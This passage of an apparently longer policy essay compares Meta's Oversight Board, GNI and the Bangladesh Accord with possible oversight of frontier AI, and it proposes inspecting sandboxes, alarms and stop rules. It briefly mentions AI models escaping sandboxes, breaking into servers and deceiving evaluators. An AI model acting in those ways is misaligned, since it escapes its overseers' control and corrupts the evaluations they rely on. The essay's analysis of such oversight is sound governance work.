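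So the Board's binding power covers only individual posts, out of billions, while its recommendations on policies that affect everyone are advisory. Advice can still have a large effect. For example, Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", near the name of a person or group it had listed as dangerous. The Board objected in 2024 that the word isn't always praise. After Meta adopted most of its advice, the Board's data team counted 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views, though news events could also have changed how often people used it.

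#### How much advice does Meta follow?

According to the five-year report, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 74% of 317, but that figure also includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. The share that Meta has carried out because the Board asked is therefore probably well below three quarters.

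Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta sorts the 89 that it was still tracking in that half-year:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

Only 24% of the recommendations on the list were complete, but that figure understates Meta's overall record because the list leaves out recommendations that Meta had finished or rejected earlier. A fairer measure would count only changes that outsiders can see. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* makes this possible by separating changes that published information confirms from those that only Meta reports.

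The category "work Meta already does" deserves particular suspicion. The Board had recommended that, in a crisis, Meta should find dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners to flag it. On 8 May 2026, Meta put that recommendation in this category and closed it. In September, Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reported that someone had used AI to fake a video of a Scottish politician making racist remarks. Meta told the Board that it had left the video up partly because none of its "trusted partner" organizations had flagged it. This case didn't involve an armed conflict or natural disaster, and users may have reported the video before May. Still, Meta seems to depend on its partners more than it implied in May.

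Meta sometimes departs from the Board's advice because of poor communication. In an early case, the Board asked for data on all of Meta's enforcement during the pandemic, and Meta answered with a promise about Covid misinformation. They had discussed the request only in writing, and the Board hadn't specified what would count as success. In some later recommendations, the Board names the evidence that will satisfy it, such as internal documents that show a change in the moderators' software. An AI oversight body could easily do the same.

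Meta can make its largest decisions without the Board, which is a harder problem. In January 2025, the company relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking program. The Board reviewed the new rules afterwards and criticized Meta's haste. It asked Meta to examine how the rules might affect minorities, and Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether that was feasible. In May 2026, Meta also rejected the Board's proposal for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content.

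The Board's future is uncertain. Carozza, one of its co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that a new payment into the trust had secured the Board's operations through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, from unnamed sources, that Meta reduced its funding significantly in 2026, plans further cuts, may stop paying after 2028 and is referring fewer cases. Both accounts could be accurate, because an irrevocable trust can keep a smaller body going until its money runs out. The Board still challenges Meta in public, as in its October statement on the company's handling of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

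No other platform has joined the Board or built one like it, although its founders hoped others would. A developer that copies the trust should fund it for longer than the first few years, let the oversight body choose its own cases, and give that body a say over major policy changes before they take effect.

### A review of 40 initiatives

*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 report by the nonprofit MSI Integrity, reviewed GNI, the Forest Stewardship Council and 38 other international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies. It concluded that such initiatives can be useful for learning and building relationships but haven't been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. Only five of the 40 had affected people or their representatives on their governing bodies.

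Defenders of these initiatives reply that the standard was too demanding. A voluntary forum has no power to award damages, so it can't be expected to do a court's job. It might still get a company to publish its suppliers' names or adopt a complaints procedure where a government had failed to. The sample may also have been too narrow, since it left out local bodies and agreements between particular companies and unions. MSI Integrity relied heavily on how initiatives were designed and on published evidence of their effects, and some initiatives may have done more good than anyone measured.

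Those replies are somewhat convincing if the alternative to an initiative is nothing. They are less convincing when governments postpone a law because an initiative exists, which is a real possibility for frontier AI. Developers and officials present the proposed bodies as protection against catastrophe, so it seems fair to ask whether those bodies would protect anyone. The review's findings on who sits on the governing bodies are easier to verify than its findings on effects, and the American AI arrangements do no better on membership.

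### Five conditions compared

The table compares the three bodies with frontier AI as it stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Bangladesh Accord | GNI | Oversight Board | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazards | Yes: cracks, wiring, locked exits | Procedures, but not secret demands | Single posts; errors across the platform are harder | Escapes and break-ins; deception is much harder |
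| Enforceable duties | Yes, by arbitration and then in court | No | Rulings on single posts, which Meta promised to obey | Some in the EU and California; none under the White House accord |
| Members' dependence on the body | Strong after Rana Plaza | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Power to inspect | Yes | Through an assessor, within the limits of secrecy laws | Mostly what Meta supplies | Mostly by the developer's consent |
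| Cost of leaving | A binding contract for five years | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and money already in the trust | Little beyond bad publicity |

The Bangladesh Accord has the best record and also does best in every row of the table. Its success could be due to any of the five conditions or to the shock of more than 1,100 deaths. The Alliance also completed a good deal of repair work with weaker duties. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

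The real failure rate could easily be higher than these cases suggest, because researchers and journalists write about bodies that follow a disaster, lose a prominent member or try something new, and mostly ignore those that stop after a few meetings. Older bodies partly fit the pattern. Members can't easily leave FINRA or the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but both oversee competitors rather than opponents. Several campaign groups left the Forest Stewardship Council and lost little by doing so.

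#### What frontier AI already has

Engineers can detect some of the hazards, such as a model leaving its sandbox or breaking into a server, much as a building inspector can find a locked exit. There are also few enough developers to inspect them all. The July intrusion hurt the developers' shared reputation, though far less than Rana Plaza hurt the clothing brands' reputation.

A credible threat of regulation also helps. Ansell and Gash found that parties are more willing to cooperate when they fear that refusing will lead to a law or a lawsuit. Developers face such a threat in California and Australia. The threat from the US federal government is much weaker, because developers can hope that the president will reject a binding rule.

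#### What developers and governments could add

Developers could take on enforceable duties without new legislation by signing a contract with their largest customers and several public interest groups, as the brands did with the unions. The contract could require developers to admit inspectors, publish verdicts and repair faults by a deadline, and it could let any signatory demand arbitration. If a developer refused to make a repair, the customers would have to stop buying the affected service. Lawyers would need to check this clause, because an agreement among buyers to boycott a supplier can break antitrust law. Each customer could reduce that risk by putting the same condition in its own purchase contract.

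A contract could also make it harder to leave. A developer might pay several years of funding into a trust at the start, agree to give at least a year's notice, and remain accountable for anything that happened before it left. These terms would make it harder to join only for appearances, but they might also discourage the least careful developers from joining at all.

Whether outside evaluators have the power to inspect depends mostly on willingness. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised them access, and could make that access a right that the companies can't withdraw after an unwelcome finding. As the GNI case shows, governments would also have to cooperate, by letting evaluators disclose at least that secrecy had limited an inspection.

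#### What it lacks

Mutual dependence is the hardest condition to create. A brand that left the Bangladesh Accord would have faced legal claims from unions and anger from shoppers who remembered the workers' deaths. Civil society groups have less leverage over an AI developer because they can withhold only their approval. Public funding would help them attend meetings, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to depend on them. A law could do that by making a release conditional on the oversight body's verdict, or by giving the groups a right to sue.

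The developers also have too many alternatives to a shared oversight body. A company that dislikes the body's decision can lobby the White House or rely on an auditor it chose itself. Ansell and Gash argue that when cooperation depends on having no alternative forum, its sponsors must first persuade courts, legislators and officials to respect the outcome. Nobody has done this in the United States, and the federal government keeps offering developers alternatives.

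Frontier AI also changes much faster than a garment factory. Factories in the Bangladesh Accord took about four years after the main inspections to fix 85% of the hazards found. If they fixed the same share of the remaining hazards each month, they fixed about 15% in the first four months. If a developer replaced its main model every four months and fixed faults at the same pace, about 85% of the old model's faults would remain when the new one arrived, and inspectors would have to start again. To fix 85% of the faults before then, the developer would have to work 12 times as fast as the factories did.

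This comparison is rough. Engineers can change a filter much faster than builders can strengthen a column, and a repair may carry over to the next model. But some faults, such as a tendency to deceive evaluators, have no known repair, and a new model can bring back a problem the developer had solved.

An AI oversight body would therefore get more lasting value from inspecting safeguards that can stay in place for years as models change, such as sandboxes, alarms and rules about who may stop a run. Inspectors can test these without agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is.
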